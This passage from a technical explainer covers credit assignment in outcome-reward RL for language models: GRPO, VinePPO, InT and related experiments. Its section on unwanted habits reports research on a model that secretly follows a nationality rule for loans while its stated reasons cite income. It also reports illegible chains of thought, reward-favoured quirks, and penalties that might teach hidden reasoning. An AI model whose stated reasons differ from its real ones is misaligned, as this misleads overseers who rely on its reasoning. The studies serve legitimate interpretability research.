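where $C$ is a limit on the mean squared size of one token's gradient. The yes-or-no example sits exactly at this ceiling. With ten choices that must all match, the squared update in a rewarded response is 25, a hundred times the 0.25 of a single token, which is the quadratic growth that Jang described. But only 2 responses in 1,024 earn the reward, so the variance is about 0.05, far below the ceiling of 2.5.

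The proposition does not cover GRPO's group baseline, but its argument still applies because the credits in a group are bounded regardless of response length. The argument fails if rewards accumulate along the response, since the standard bound then grows with the cube of the length. It also fails with clipping on stale samples, because the weighted token gradients no longer average to zero.

Wei and colleagues also measured the growth in two simulated control tasks. They used the *noise scale*, which is the variance of the gradient estimate from one attempt divided by the squared magnitude of the average gradient. As the number of actions rose from 5 to 200, GRPO's noise scale rose from 13 to 533 in Pendulum and from 144 to 4,032 in HalfCheetah. A 40-fold increase in actions therefore raised the noise scale 41-fold and 28-fold, while quadratic growth would have raised it 1,600-fold. The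 average gradient also changed with the number of actions, so the match with linear growth in variance is only approximate.

There is less evidence for language models. In *VL Norm*, He, Luo and colleagues (2025) sampled 128 responses to one mathematics question from a 7-billion-parameter model and computed the gradient from each. In the last layer's attention matrices, the squared distance between a response's gradient and the average gradient rose roughly in proportion to the response's length. Their derivation of this relationship ignores the covariances between tokens' gradients, including those that the reward creates.

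Length is only a rough guide to noise, however, because a token the model was nearly certain to write adds almost none. For a choice between two words, the mean squared push on the raw scores is 0.5 if the odds are even and about 0.02 if one word has a probability of 99%, so a thousand such near-certain tokens add about as much noise as 40 even choices. Li and colleagues, who proposed the optimal token baseline, added up these squared pushes over whole responses. The totals differed widely between responses of the same length, and a longer response could have a lower total than a shorter one in the same group.

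*VL Norm* uses length to control noise by giving each response in a group a weight inversely proportional to its length, with the weights adding up to a constant. He, Luo and colleagues call the result unbiased, which is true only if long and short responses have the same expected gradient, and in general they don't. Still, a 3-billion-parameter model trained this way reached 84.7% accuracy on an arithmetic puzzle called CountDown, compared with 78.1% when all responses had equal weight. The reduction in noise may have outweighed the bias there.

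Noise can also make training collapse. Li and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter model on fresh samples with group-mean baselines. The model improved for hundreds of steps, then its gradient surged and its scores collapsed. Their proposed baseline averages the group's rewards at each position, giving more weight to responses that have accumulated larger squared pushes so far. With this baseline, training stayed stable, and groups of 4 responses did about as well as groups of 32. Only the baseline changed, so this is good evidence that noise contributed to the collapse.

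### Do the gradients in a group point the same way?

Mishra and colleagues looked for a different drawback of uniform credit in an ICML 2026 workshop paper. They trained Nemotron-4B on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, with groups of 2, 4 and 8 responses. Every 50 steps, they stacked the responses' gradient contributions for selected layers into a matrix with one row per response and computed its effective rank, $(\sum_i \sigma_i)^2 / \sum_i \sigma_i^2$. The singular values $\sigma_i$ measure the matrix's strength along its separate directions, so a matrix with equal strength in five directions and none in any others has an effective rank of 5.

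The effective rank was about 2 for every group size. Mishra and colleagues conclude that each GRPO step moves the parameters along only about two directions, and they identify uniform credit as the bottleneck.

The measurement shows that the contributions in a group of 8 were far from equally strong and independent, but not that uniform credit was the cause. With two responses, the matrix has only two rows, so an effective rank of 2 is the maximum. Token-level credit would also produce one row per response, and the paper has no comparison run that uses it. Mishra and colleagues hypothesize that responses to the same prompt have similar gradients because they share much of their wording.

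Unequal outcomes can also lower the effective rank. Suppose seven of eight responses are correct, and all eight have gradients of equal length at right angles to one another. GRPO gives the wrong response an advantage of −2.65 and each correct one +0.38. The effective rank is then 3.5, whereas it would be 8 if the advantages were equal in size.

Extra responses can still help when the effective rank is low. A training step sums the rows and moves the parameters along that sum, which is a single direction under any credit scheme. More responses make that direction more accurate, and larger groups did learn faster in the same experiment.

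### About one bit per response

Information theory gives another way to measure how little information a final score provides. A bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question whose two answers are equally likely. *LoRA Without Regret*, from the AI company Thinking Machines, argues that supervised learning, in which a model learns to predict a given text, provides information at every token, while outcome training provides about one bit per response, regardless of its length.

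A pass-or-fail reward carries at most one bit of information, and only when the model gets the question right half the time. At a success rate of 90% it carries 0.47 bits, and at 0.1% about 0.01 bits. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025) estimates that next-token prediction offers about 3 bits per token late in pretraining, while outcome training on responses of more than 10,000 tokens offers less than 0.0001 bits per token. The essay adds that these figures are upper limits on what a model could learn, that partial scores could raise them, and that some information is worth much more than other information.

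If outcome training supplies so little information, a small change to the model should be able to hold it. Thinking Machines tested this with LoRA, which freezes the model's weights and trains a small add-on to each weight matrix. Training on about 10,000 MATH problems with 32 responses each supplied at most 320,000 bits, one per response. The smallest standard LoRA for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, with 3 million parameters, matched training the full model. At one bit per response, DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a version of R1 trained with reinforcement learning alone, received at most 5.3 million bits.

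Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) went much further in *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*. They fixed random directions of change in advance and trained only a few numbers that set how far to move along them. Training 13 such numbers with GRPO raised a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model from 76% to 91% on GSM8K, while supervised training of the same 13 numbers reached 83%.

The 13 numbers occupy 208 bits. Training made three passes through 7,500 problems, with four responses per problem each time, for a total of 90,000 rewards. At a limit of one bit per response, those rewards could carry up to 90,000 bits, far more than the 13 numbers can hold. The model already had most of the skill, so the task needed only a tiny adjustment.

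The result is weaker in other settings. In a second set of experiments by Morris and colleagues, the same model scored 88.2% on GSM8K before training and 91.8% with 13 trained parameters. Across six benchmarks, training 13 parameters recovered about two-thirds of the gain from training the whole model. For a Qwen model specialized in mathematics, training 196 parameters recovered only 29%. Llama models needed more parameters than Qwen models throughout, and Morris and colleagues suggest that Qwen's pretraining data may have included similar problems.

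These experiments all used one credit per response, so they show that uniform credit can produce a useful small update, but not how much faster less noisy credit would produce it. A finer scheme that uses only the same responses and rewards can extract more from them, but the count of bits implies that it cannot add information about the task. Sampling new continuations does add information, because each one brings another reward, and so does using a judge or a reference solution.

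### Averaging removes noise but not bias

Learning from a reward can still be fast despite its low bit count, because those bits concern only success. A model that learns to predict a worked solution, by contrast, must also learn its phrasing, layout and order of remarks, most of which have no bearing on whether the answer is right. Morris and colleagues argue that over many sampled responses, the effects of features that correlate with reward add up, while those of other features cancel out.

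That is a fair reply to the claim that outcome training must be hopelessly inefficient, and it fits the results with very small adapters. But a reward doesn't show which token earned it, and for a choice like "Okay" the noise takes hundreds of occurrences to cancel. Outcome training also needs a starting model that succeeds reasonably often, since rewards that are nearly always zero carry almost no information.

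Uniform credit has one advantage over a biased scheme, because more responses reduce noise but not bias. After 278 occurrences of "Okay", uniform credit gives the word an average of 0, give or take 0.03. A scheme that wrongly gives it an average of +0.25 will still do so after a million occurrences.

Wei and colleagues turn this into a formula for how closely an update from $B$ responses points along the true gradient:

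$$\mathbb{E}[\cos] \approx \frac{c}{\sqrt{1 + \nu/B}}.$$

Here $\nu$ is the noise scale, and $c$ is the cosine between the estimator's average direction and the true gradient. $c$ is 1 for an unbiased method and lower for one whose average points in a different direction. A larger batch shrinks $\nu/B$ but can't raise the result above $c$.

Suppose an unbiased method has a noise scale of 1,000, and a finer but biased one has a noise scale of 100 and $c = 0.8$. With 100 responses per update, the expected cosine is 0.57 for the biased method and 0.30 for the unbiased one. The two are equal at 1,500 responses per update, and the unbiased method is better above that. Whether a developer uses more than 1,500 depends on how much responses cost to generate.

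The formula closely matched measurements in the two control tasks, with a median error of 0.003 in HalfCheetah and 0.015 in Pendulum. It is a rougher guide for language model training, because stale samples, length weights and clipping also bias GRPO's update away from the true gradient, and a larger batch does not remove that bias.

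## Useless and unwanted habits found in outcome-trained models

Models trained on outcome rewards often write text that doesn't help them reach the answer, and some pick up habits that their developers never wanted. Uniform credit alone doesn't explain the useless text. It raises the probability of every token in a successful response, useful or not, but a useless token's credit averages zero given its prefix.

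### Reasoning about loans

In *Do models say what they learn?*, Arditi and colleagues (2025) used GRPO to train a 7-billion-parameter Qwen chat model to approve or reject applications for a $5,000 loan. The hidden rule was to approve every Canadian and reject every American. The model earned 2 points for a correct recommendation and up to 1 more for putting its reasoning and recommendation in the right tags and giving a valid answer.

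The trained model followed the rule on 99.5% of 2,000 new applications, but it never gave nationality as a reason and wrote about income, age and employment instead. When two applicants differed only in nationality, it dismissed the Canadian's yearly deficit of $1,090 but treated the same deficit as a serious risk for the American.

The blog post *Vestigial reasoning in RL* (2025) compares reasoning like this to a vestigial organ, because it accompanied high rewards at some point in training and stayed after the model stopped needing it. To test the idea, Arditi forced the trained model to give its recommendation without reasoning first. It still followed the rule 73.6% of the time under the original instructions, and 81.3% when the instructions asked only for a recommendation. Guessing would give 50%. The model had followed the rule 99.5% of the time without this intervention, and the post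 attributes the drop to the unfamiliar format.

Another test complicates this reading. Arditi and colleagues took 1,200 responses whose reasoning didn't mention nationality, switched the nationality in the prompt, kept the old reasoning, and had the model write a new recommendation. About 85% of the recommendations stayed the same, so the model was mostly following its written reasoning rather than the prompt. One reader suggested that the model decides before it starts writing, then reads the decision back from its own text because this is easier than finding one word in the prompt. If so, the model uses the reasoning when it is there but could largely do without it.

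### Correlation with reward is not enough

According to *Vestigial reasoning in RL*, training reinforces patterns of reasoning because they correlate with reward, whether or not they cause it. The post's main evidence comes from loan rules based on attributes such as education or net income. For each rule, Arditi and colleagues checked whether the untrained model was right more often when its reasoning explicitly used the relevant attribute. If it was, training tended to make the model use the attribute more in its reasoning. If it was right less often, training tended to make the model use the attribute less, though the changes were modest in both cases.

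This evidence doesn't separate correlation from causation, because the untrained model's reasoning probably affects its recommendation. Suppose the rule is to approve applicants whose income exceeds their expenses. Writing that an applicant has a healthy surplus makes approval more likely, so the sentence raises the chance of reward. Under the opposite rule, the same sentence lowers it. The sentence's true advantage is positive under the first rule and negative under the second, so exact credit would have pushed the model in the same directions.

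Later the model learns to apply the rule regardless of the reasoning it has written. The sentence then has an advantage of zero, so training stops reinforcing it but doesn't remove it. This version of the vestigial account is consistent with the proof that uniform credit is correct on average, and it gives uniform credit no special role in explaining why the sentence persists.

On average, training does not reinforce a remark that has no effect on the recommendation, because the credits for it cancel out. The post's stronger claim, that training ingrains whatever thoughts happen to accompany a correct decision, is therefore wrong on average. Such a remark can still spread or survive for several other reasons, and exact credit, meaning each token's true advantage, would eliminate only some of them.

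| Why the habit spreads or survives | What exact credit would do | Evidence to look for |
|---|---|---|
| It happened to occur in successful responses | Prevent most of it | Repeated training runs produce different habits |
| It is useful elsewhere and spreads through shared parameters | Nothing, on average | The habit raises success in some contexts |
| The model already had it, and it does no harm | Nothing | The habit was common before training |
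| Length weights, clipping or stale samples bias the update | Help only if the bias goes too | The habit fades when developers correct the bias |
| The grader gives it higher scores | Reinforce it more efficiently | Adding the habit to a response raises its score |

When there are many candidate habits, chance alone can strongly reinforce some useless ones. Suppose a thousand useless phrases each occur eight times in a training step, on questions that the model gets right half the time. About 35 of them will appear in at least seven correct answers and receive an average credit of +0.375 or more, which exceeds the +0.3 that method A received in the earlier example for helping. About 35 others will be discouraged just as strongly, so chance is a poor explanation when the same useless habit grows in one run after another.

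Spillover is harder to attribute to uniform credit. Checking a calculation helps while the answer is still in doubt, but credit for those checks may also make the model check when the answer is no longer in doubt. Exact credit gives the same average update as uniform credit, so it would cause the same spillover.

Developers can also keep uniform credit and add a length penalty to discourage useless but harmless text. A commenter on the post doubted that vestigial reasoning would survive training with such a penalty, at least on familiar inputs and with a pure outcome reward. The author agreed that the penalty would probably remove it, but warned that the penalty might also teach the model to hide information in fewer words.

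A small penalty would work slowly, however. At 0.001 per token, a useless 50-token sentence lowers the reward by 0.05. If the model writes the sentence half the time, the sentence's advantage is −0.025. On a question that the model gets right half the time, the reward is noisy enough that the sentence must occur about 1,600 times before its average credit is twice its standard error.

### Reasoning that stops mattering

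Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, measured how GRPO changes the role of written reasoning across many tasks. Their first metric, the Causal Importance of Reasoning (CIR), comes from cutting the reasoning off after each token and forcing an answer. Let $p_k$ be the probability that the model gives its original answer after the first $k$ reasoning tokens, and $p_T$ the probability after all $T$ of them. Then

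$$\text{CIR} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{k=1}^{T} \text{JS}(p_k, p_T),$$

where JS, the Jensen–Shannon divergence, measures how far apart the two probabilities are. CIR is zero if the model is as sure of its answer at the start as at the end.

Low CIR doesn't always mean the reasoning was useless. If the probability of the answer jumps from 0 to 1 a tenth of the way through, and the rest is checking, CIR is a tenth of its maximum even though the opening steps were essential.

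The other metric, Sufficiency of Reasoning (SR), measures whether someone else could get the answer from the reasoning alone. The researchers delete any explicit statement of the answer, then have GPT-4o-mini follow the reasoning once with the question and once without it. A response scores 1 if the two results agree and 0 otherwise. The metric also penalizes sound reasoning that doesn't repeat the numbers in the question.

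Yu and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on each of 40 tasks from ReasoningGym, a collection of automatically graded puzzles and exercises. They chose tasks the model could already do sometimes. CIR fell on 19 of the tasks and SR on 17. CIR ended below 0.1 on 18 tasks. Tasks that started with low scores tended to end with low scores, with a rank correlation of 0.40 for CIR and 0.62 for SR.

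To find out whether reasoning helped the model learn, the researchers repeated the training with instructions to answer directly. On tasks where both metrics had ended below 0.15, the model trained to answer directly finished about 5 percentage points more accurate on average. Where either metric was high, the model trained with reasoning finished 18 points more accurate. The model apparently learned many of the tasks without needing to reason in writing.

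In some cases the reasoning almost disappeared. On futoshiki, a number-placement puzzle, a 3-billion-parameter Llama model ended up writing only "reasoning process here", the placeholder from its instructions. On the hardest problems in MATH, by contrast, the Qwen model's accuracy rose from 11% to 56%, its CIR from 0.23 to 0.51, and its SR from 0.23 to 0.42. Reasoning thus became more important under the same credit rule on a task that seems to require it.

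Yu and colleagues tried two remedies, both of which kept uniform credit. In one, they trained the model to imitate examples of reasoning before reinforcement learning. They picked eight tasks on which both metrics had ended near zero, and used between 2 and 512 examples from OpenAI's o3-mini, with the final answers left out. After GRPO training, CIR was about 0.4 with 64 or 512 examples, compared with 0.05 without any. SR reached about 0.65 with 64 examples and 0.75 with 512, compared with less than 0.1 without any. Accuracy rose from about 30% to between 50% and 63% with the larger sets.

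The other remedy was to add a response's CIR or SR to its outcome reward. Rewarding one metric generally raised both, and accuracy stayed about the same. A model could raise SR just by repeating the question in its reasoning, so the researchers also scored the reasoning after deleting paraphrases of the question, and SR still improved.

Models trained with uniform credit can therefore still produce reasoning that affects the answer and that others can follow. These experiments can't show whether uniform credit made the original decline worse, because no run used finer credit. On tasks that the model can do without reasoning, the reasoning tokens have little or no advantage, so exact credit would not train the model to make them more informative.

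### Checking an answer that is already right

Models often keep reasoning well after they could have answered. In *How Much Thinking is Enough?*, Zhai, Yan and colleagues (2026) took 1,880 correct responses from four reasoning models, cut each one off after successive steps, and forced an answer. On average, 61% to 93% of the steps came after the model first answered correctly. When GPT-4o-mini read the partial reasoning instead, the range was 31% to 60%.

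These figures probably overstate how much of the text is useless. A model that answers correctly once from a partial response might not do so every time. If further steps raise the chance of success from 60% to 95%, they have a large combined advantage, but this test could count all of them as redundant. Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* describes a 2025 study of individual steps, which found that 30% to 60% of them had little effect on the answer.

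Zhai and colleagues attribute the problem to the reward. They model reasoning as a series of attempts at progress, each of which succeeds with probability $p$, and a correct answer takes $K$ successes. They prove that if the reward doesn't penalize length, no policy with a finite expected length is optimal, whatever the training algorithm. This requires that the model can't detect when it has made enough progress. If it could, stopping at the $K$th success would always give a correct answer, after $K/p$ attempts on average. Under these assumptions, further attempts at progress raise the expected reward, but idle repetition doesn't change it. The theorem therefore explains why training doesn't discourage repetition, but not why repetition would increase.

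There is some evidence that unnecessary checking increases during training. In *Dynamic Rollout Editing for Reducing Overthinking in RL-Trained Reasoning Models*, Wei, Shi and colleagues (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter base model with GRPO and found the first sentence in each response where the correct answer appeared. As training went on, the model used more checking words both before and after that point. Among responses to the same question, successful ones also repeated their final answer more often than failed ones. Wei, Shi and colleagues conclude that GRPO reinforces this repetition because it gives the solution and the extra checking the same positive credit.

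But comparing successes with failures doesn't measure the effect of checking. Once a response contains the right answer, the relevant comparison is between checking again and stopping, and uniform credit favors neither on average if both succeed equally often. Checking after the answer may grow because checks before the answer are useful and the habit carries over, or because later checks sometimes catch an error.

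To reduce the repetition, Wei, Shi and colleagues cut successful responses off soon after the answer appeared and trained the model to prefer the shortened versions. In three models that could already reason at length, this reduced thinking to 72–78% of its original length and kept average accuracy within a percentage point of the original. The method scores a shortened correct response higher than an unedited one, so it changes the reward as well as the credit. Ordinary GRPO also shortened the same models' thinking, to 91–98% of the original length, so uniform credit does not always make overthinking worse.

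### Gibberish that may be useful

Some outcome-trained models write reasoning that people can't follow. *Reasoning Models Sometimes Output Illegible Chains of Thought* (2025) examined 14 models and found that DeepSeek's R1 and R1-Zero and Alibaba's QwQ often mixed nonsensical phrases, random words and non-English characters into their reasoning, then gave coherent final answers. Claude models were much more legible. Reasoning was less legible on harder questions and, among models trained with similar methods, in larger models.

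This illegible text may be useful to the model. In the study, cutting off the reasoning where it became too hard to read reduced accuracy by 53%. But the cut may also have removed useful legible text further on, so the drop doesn't show that the illegible text itself helped. If illegible tokens do help the model reach the answer, exact credit would reinforce them.

*CWM* (2025), Meta's report on its open coding model Code World Model, links gibberish more directly to reinforcement. Gibberish usually lowered rewards and became less common early in training. It could increase again later, especially in long software engineering tasks, when some responses containing it succeeded and training reinforced them.

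If gibberish lowers the chance of success, uniform credit should reduce it on average, which fits the early decline. The later rise could be noise, because a very rare token gets almost the full push from a single lucky success and occurs too seldom for failures to cancel that push soon. Of the habits described here, this one best fits the complaint about uniform credit.

Even so, the rise in gibberish may have other causes. Some of the training samples in *CWM* came from versions of the model up to 100 steps old, which can bias the update. Dividing by response length or by the group's standard deviation does not explain the rise, because *CWM* did neither. Meta discarded any response containing a token from the rarer part of the vocabulary that the model had given a probability below about one in 950,000. The gibberish then stopped increasing, but this does not show whether finer credit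 would have had the same effect.

### Goblins that the reward favored

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) attributes ChatGPT's odd habit of mentioning goblins mainly to the reward used in training. After the release of GPT-5.1, the word "goblin" became 175% more common in ChatGPT's responses. An optional "Nerdy" personality accounted for 2.5% of responses but 66.7% of the mentions.

OpenAI then compared training responses to the same problems with and without "goblin" or "gremlin". The reward meant to encourage the Nerdy personality gave higher scores to the responses with these words in 76.2% of the datasets OpenAI examined. These responses may also have been more playful in other ways, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the words. But if a creature metaphor raises the score, it has a positive advantage, and more exact credit would teach it to the model faster.

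The habit also spread to responses without the Nerdy instructions, where the reward did not apply. During training, creature words increased by nearly the same proportion in these responses as in those with the instructions. OpenAI also found many such words in the model-written examples it used to train GPT-5.5 by imitation, which could reinforce the habit again. Exact credit would not prevent either kind of spread. OpenAI retired the personality, removed the reward and filtered creature words out of its training data.

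### What a fair comparison would need

None of these studies trained the same model with both uniform and finer credit under the same reward, so they can't show that uniform credit caused a habit to grow. Even a habit that is absent before training and useless afterward may have helped during training, like the reasoning in the loan task.

A fair test would start several uniform-credit and several finer-credit runs from the same model, with the same reward and questions. Researchers could then take prefixes where the habit might appear, sample continuations with and without it, and compare their success rates at different stages of training. If the habit never affected success rates, grew in only some uniform-credit runs, and stayed rare with finer credit, noise would be the likely cause. If it grew equally under both, researchers would have to look for another cause.

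The finer method must also avoid adding a preference of its own. For instance, *Know When to Stop* (2026) gives full credit to the first time a response reaches the correct answer and progressively less to each consecutive confirmation. A model trained this way might well check its answers less, but that could be because the method discourages repetition, not because it measures the effect of each check more accurately.

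## Training experiments that restart answers midway to value each step

A researcher can test whether a reasoning step helped by cutting the answer just before and just after the step, letting the model finish several times from each point, and comparing the success rates. Each success rate is a Monte Carlo estimate, which approximates an expected value by averaging random samples. VinePPO, developed by Kazemnejad and colleagues, uses these estimates in place of PPO's critic.

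### From continuations to credit

VinePPO splits a response into $n$ reasoning steps. Write $h_i$ for the prompt plus the first $i$ steps. From each $h_i$, the current model writes $K$ fresh continuations, which earn outcome rewards $R_i^{(1)}, \dots, R_i^{(K)}$. The estimated value of the prefix and the credit for step $i$ are

$$\hat V(h_i) = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} R_i^{(k)}, \qquad \hat A_i = \hat V(h_i) - \hat V(h_{i-1}).$$

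Every token in step $i$ gets the credit $\hat A_i$. After the last step, nothing is left to sample, so the response's actual reward $R$ replaces $\hat V(h_n)$. VinePPO uses the continuations only to value prefixes, whereas some branching methods also train on them.

This credit is correct on average when the samples are fresh. The estimate before the step is a baseline, because it doesn't depend on what the step contains, and the estimate after the step averages to the true value at that point. VinePPO still gives every token within a step the same credit, so in any single response it can't separate a decisive symbol from the words around it.

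In a survey of credit assignment, Zhang instead gives VinePPO's credit as the reward of the whole response minus the estimated value of the prefix. That formula would use the continuations only to estimate a baseline, as PPO uses its critic at $\lambda = 1$. It is also correct on average, but it includes the noise from everything the model writes after the step. Prakash and Buvanesh (2025), in *What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?*, ran VinePPO's released code and describe the credit as the difference between the estimated values before and after the step.

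### Three steps and four continuations

Suppose a correct response has three steps. Step 1 is an opening that leaves the chance of success at 50%, step 2 picks a method that raises it to 80%, and step 3 carries out the method. With $K = 4$ continuations from each point, suppose two succeed from the prompt, one after step 1, and three after step 2. The estimated values are then 0.5, 0.25 and 0.75, and the finished response gets its actual reward of 1.

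| Step | True advantage | VinePPO's credit | Reward minus prefix value | Uniform credit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1: opening | 0 | −0.25 | +0.5 | +0.5 |
| 2: method | +0.3 | +0.5 | +0.75 | +0.5 |
| 3: rest of the answer | +0.2 | +0.25 | +0.25 | +0.5 |

The true value after step 1 is 0.5, but by chance only one of four continuations succeeded, giving an estimate of 0.25. Because neighboring steps share an estimate, this error makes the opening look harmful and the method look better than it is.

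VinePPO can also give positive credit to a step in a wrong answer. If step 3 had gone wrong, step 2 would still have received +0.5. It would have received −0.25 under the formula in Zhang's survey and −0.5 under uniform credit.

With four continuations, every credit is a multiple of 0.25, so no single estimate can equal the method's true advantage of +0.3. The opening would get its correct credit of zero only 27% of the time. The method, although it is the most useful step, would get zero or negative credit 28% of the time.

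Whether VinePPO improves on uniform credit depends on how many continuations it samples from each prefix. With a perfect baseline, uniform credit for the opening has a standard deviation of 0.5. VinePPO's credit has a standard deviation of 0.71 with one continuation per prefix, 0.5 with two, and 0.35 with four. The benefit is much larger late in an answer, once the result is nearly settled. If the model succeeds 99% of the time both before and after a useless step, four continuations nearly always give the step a credit close to zero, while uniform credit nearly always gives it +0.5.

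### VinePPO against PPO and uniform credit

Kazemnejad and colleagues trained RhoMath (1.1 billion parameters) and DeepSeekMath (7 billion) separately on GSM8K and MATH. They first trained each model to imitate the dataset's solutions. Every reinforcement learning method then started from the same checkpoint and trained on 64 responses per question, eight in each of eight passes. VinePPO used nine continuations per prefix by default. The researchers tuned the settings for PPO and reused all of them for VinePPO, but tuned GRPO and RLOO separately.

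The table gives the percentage of test questions that each model answered correctly in one attempt.

| Model and test | Before | RLOO | GRPO | PPO | VinePPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RhoMath, GSM8K | 40.3 | 44.5 | 44.6 | 50.1 | 53.4 |
| RhoMath, MATH | 15.5 | 17.3 | 17.8 | 18.1 | 23.0 |
| DeepSeekMath, GSM8K | 69.6 | 75.3 | 74.8 | 78.9 | 80.1 |
| DeepSeekMath, MATH | 32.8 | 36.8 | 36.4 | 42.8 | 46.0 |

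VinePPO beat GRPO by 5 to 10 percentage points and PPO by 1 to 5. The comparison with PPO is better controlled because the methods differ only in how they estimate value, with VinePPO using continuations and PPO using a critic, but it doesn't test uniform credit. That comparison relies on GRPO and RLOO, whose other settings also differ from VinePPO's.

RhoMath's score on MATH rose from 19.9% with one continuation per prefix to 21.2% with three and 23.0% with nine. Even one continuation beat PPO, which is a little surprising because a single continuation gives a very noisy estimate when success and failure are equally likely. Many prefixes may have been far from even odds, where one continuation is much more informative.

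The budget of 64 responses per question excludes the continuations, so VinePPO generated far more text than the other methods. Each of its training steps took up to twice as long as PPO's for the larger model, DeepSeekMath, and up to five times as long for the smaller one, RhoMath. On the same hardware, it still reached PPO's best accuracy on MATH in about two-thirds of the time for DeepSeekMath and a third for RhoMath. Continuations are therefore a good replacement for PPO's critic in these experiments, but the results don't show whether they beat using the same computation to generate more responses with uniform credit.

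### Where the critic went wrong

VinePPO's estimates identified the best of five candidate steps with high accuracy throughout training, while the accuracy of PPO's critic was close to chance for most of training. The critic also often gave high values to partial answers from which the model nearly always failed, and low values to those from which it nearly always succeeded.

The researchers counted an estimate as accurate if it fell within 0.05 of the success rate over 256 continuations. The critic's accuracy started low and reached about 65%, while VinePPO's stayed between 70% and 90%. But nine continuations can't produce an estimate within 0.05 of one half, since the nearest possible values are 4/9 and 5/9. VinePPO's high accuracy must therefore come largely from prefixes where the result was already fairly certain, so it is weaker evidence of how well VinePPO values steps taken when the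 result was in doubt.

The critic's value estimates became less accurate later in the response, while VinePPO's became more accurate. Kazemnejad and colleagues suspect that the critic had memorized the openings of familiar problems and could not generalize to the more varied text that followed. VinePPO's sampled continuations don't have this problem, and they become more consistent as the prefix determines more of the answer.

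A better critic might achieve some of the same gains without the extra sampling. *TPPO* (2026) changes how the critic represents value. Its critic outputs a number at each position, and the running total gives the log-odds of success.

### When every continuation fails

VinePPO gives a step zero credit if all the continuations from before and after it fail, because both value estimates are then zero. Prakash and Buvanesh tested this on the task of finding a path through a star-shaped network. They used a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model and three continuations per prefix.

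On an easy version with three branches, the model started with a success rate of about 20%. VinePPO learned the task in fewer training steps than Dr. GRPO, which uses uniform credit. But each VinePPO step took about five times as long, so VinePPO saves time only if it needs less than a fifth as many steps.

When the task had ten branches of ten nodes each, the untrained model never succeeded, and neither method learned anything. Prakash and Buvanesh ran VinePPO for about five times as long as Dr. GRPO and also tried more continuations, but neither change helped.

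Prakash and Buvanesh then tried valuing the steps with continuations from stronger models, which solved the hard version 65% and 85% of the time. This gave non-zero credits to about half the steps or slightly more, but the model being trained still failed and often ended up repeating characters. They suspect that the stronger models were too different from the one being trained. A prefix that a stronger model can finish may be useless to a weaker one, so the credits no longer estimate the weaker model's advantages.

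Adding problems of intermediate difficulty and training with uniform credit did work. The model learned to search five branches of five nodes and then solved the larger networks too. Much easier problems didn't help on their own, because the model could solve them with shortcuts such as checking only two branches.

### InT rewrites the wrong step

When problems are hard and answers are long, continuations take a lot of compute and provide little information. For a response with 100 equally long steps, nine continuations from each prefix would generate about as much text as 450 full responses. Yang, Bai and colleagues (2026) worked with such problems in *InT*. More than 60% of the first errors in wrong responses came after the 50th step, and at the start of training, more than 80% of response groups contained no correct answer.

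InT, short for intervention training, prompts the model to repair its own wrong response. Given a reference solution, the model checks each step of its attempt, finds the first error, and writes a single replacement step, called an intervention. Yang and colleagues discard interventions that contain the final answer. They sample 32 continuations from each remaining intervention and keep it if at least one succeeds. This left interventions for 1,076 of roughly 4,500 hard problems.

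Next, InT fine-tunes the model to imitate the correct opening of its attempt followed by the intervention. Finally, it runs ordinary GRPO, with uniform credit. InT uses continuations only to filter the corrections, and the fine-tuning teaches the model what to write instead of the error. It doesn't score steps, although Zhang's survey describes it as crediting a step according to whether changing it alters the result.

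Yang and colleagues tested the interventions on 334 problems that a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model had failed 128 times each.

| Where the model continues from | Success rate | Problems solved at least once |
|---|---|---|
| Just before the error | 0.0726% | 31 |
| Just after the error | 0.0713% | 29 |
| Just after the intervention | 1.56% | 80 |

The success rates and problem counts are not quite consistent. With 32 continuations per problem, solving 29 problems would require a success rate of at least 0.27%, so the two columns probably come from different samples or averages. Both still show the same pattern.

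The error had almost no effect on the chance of success, because the model also nearly always failed when continuing from the prefix before it. VinePPO would therefore have given the error almost no credit, positive or negative, even with unlimited continuations. The intervention had a clear positive advantage, but the model would rarely have written it unprompted, and a method that scores only sampled steps can't reinforce one the model never writes.

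Much of the benefit came from the reference solution. Without it, the model's interventions raised the success rate to only 0.171%. The fine-tuned model also solved fewer problems when it was trained to imitate the successful continuations as well. In a test on 235 problems, it solved 111 at least once, compared with 202 without the continuations. Yang and colleagues suggest that copying full solutions leaves the model less varied and therefore less able to explore in later training.

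Yang and colleagues tested the full method on 40 olympiad-level problems selected from IMO-AnswerBench, where it scored 25.6%. They emphasize the gain of nearly 14 points over the untrained model, which scored 11.7%, but GRPO alone reached 23.5%, so InT added about 2 points. Their reported average across benchmarks, 33.7 for InT and 28.3 for GRPO alone, includes performance on the training problems. Averaging only the four tests gives 34.9 for InT and 32.0 for GRPO.

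Plain GRPO did not use the reference solutions, so part of even this smaller gain may come from the extra information. Yang and colleagues also tried other ways of using the solutions before GRPO. Having the model rewrite its entire answer with the solution in view led to an average of 28.7 on the same four tests, and having it imitate the solutions directly led to 21.2. Short corrections therefore seem to make better use of the same information. This may be because they target the error, or because nearly all of the text is still the model's own, as interventions were typically under 200 tokens in responses that averaged almost 7,000.

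### Feeding text back in doesn't restore the exact state

VinePPO assumes that feeding a prefix back into the model returns it to the point where it left off, but the model's internal values can differ slightly. The software stores intermediate results for every token as it generates. If it recomputes them from the prefix, it groups the arithmetic differently, and rounding then slightly changes the probabilities. When two possible next tokens are almost tied, this can change which one the software draws, and the rest of the continuation may then differ.

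*Re-feeding Is Not Replaying* (Matteson, 2026) measured how much this affects credit for single tokens. In the main experiment, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model answered 40 GSM8K problems. Matteson picked tokens where the model's top two choices were close, then sampled four continuations after the token the model had written and four after the runner-up. The token's credit was the difference between the two success rates.

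Matteson computed each credit three times with the same random seeds, twice by resuming from the stored state and once by feeding the text back in. Among the 636 tokens with at least one nonzero estimate, feeding the text back in changed whether the credit was positive, negative or zero in 33.8% of cases, compared with 15.1% for resuming a second time. The credit switched between positive and negative in 3.9% and 1.1% of cases, respectively.

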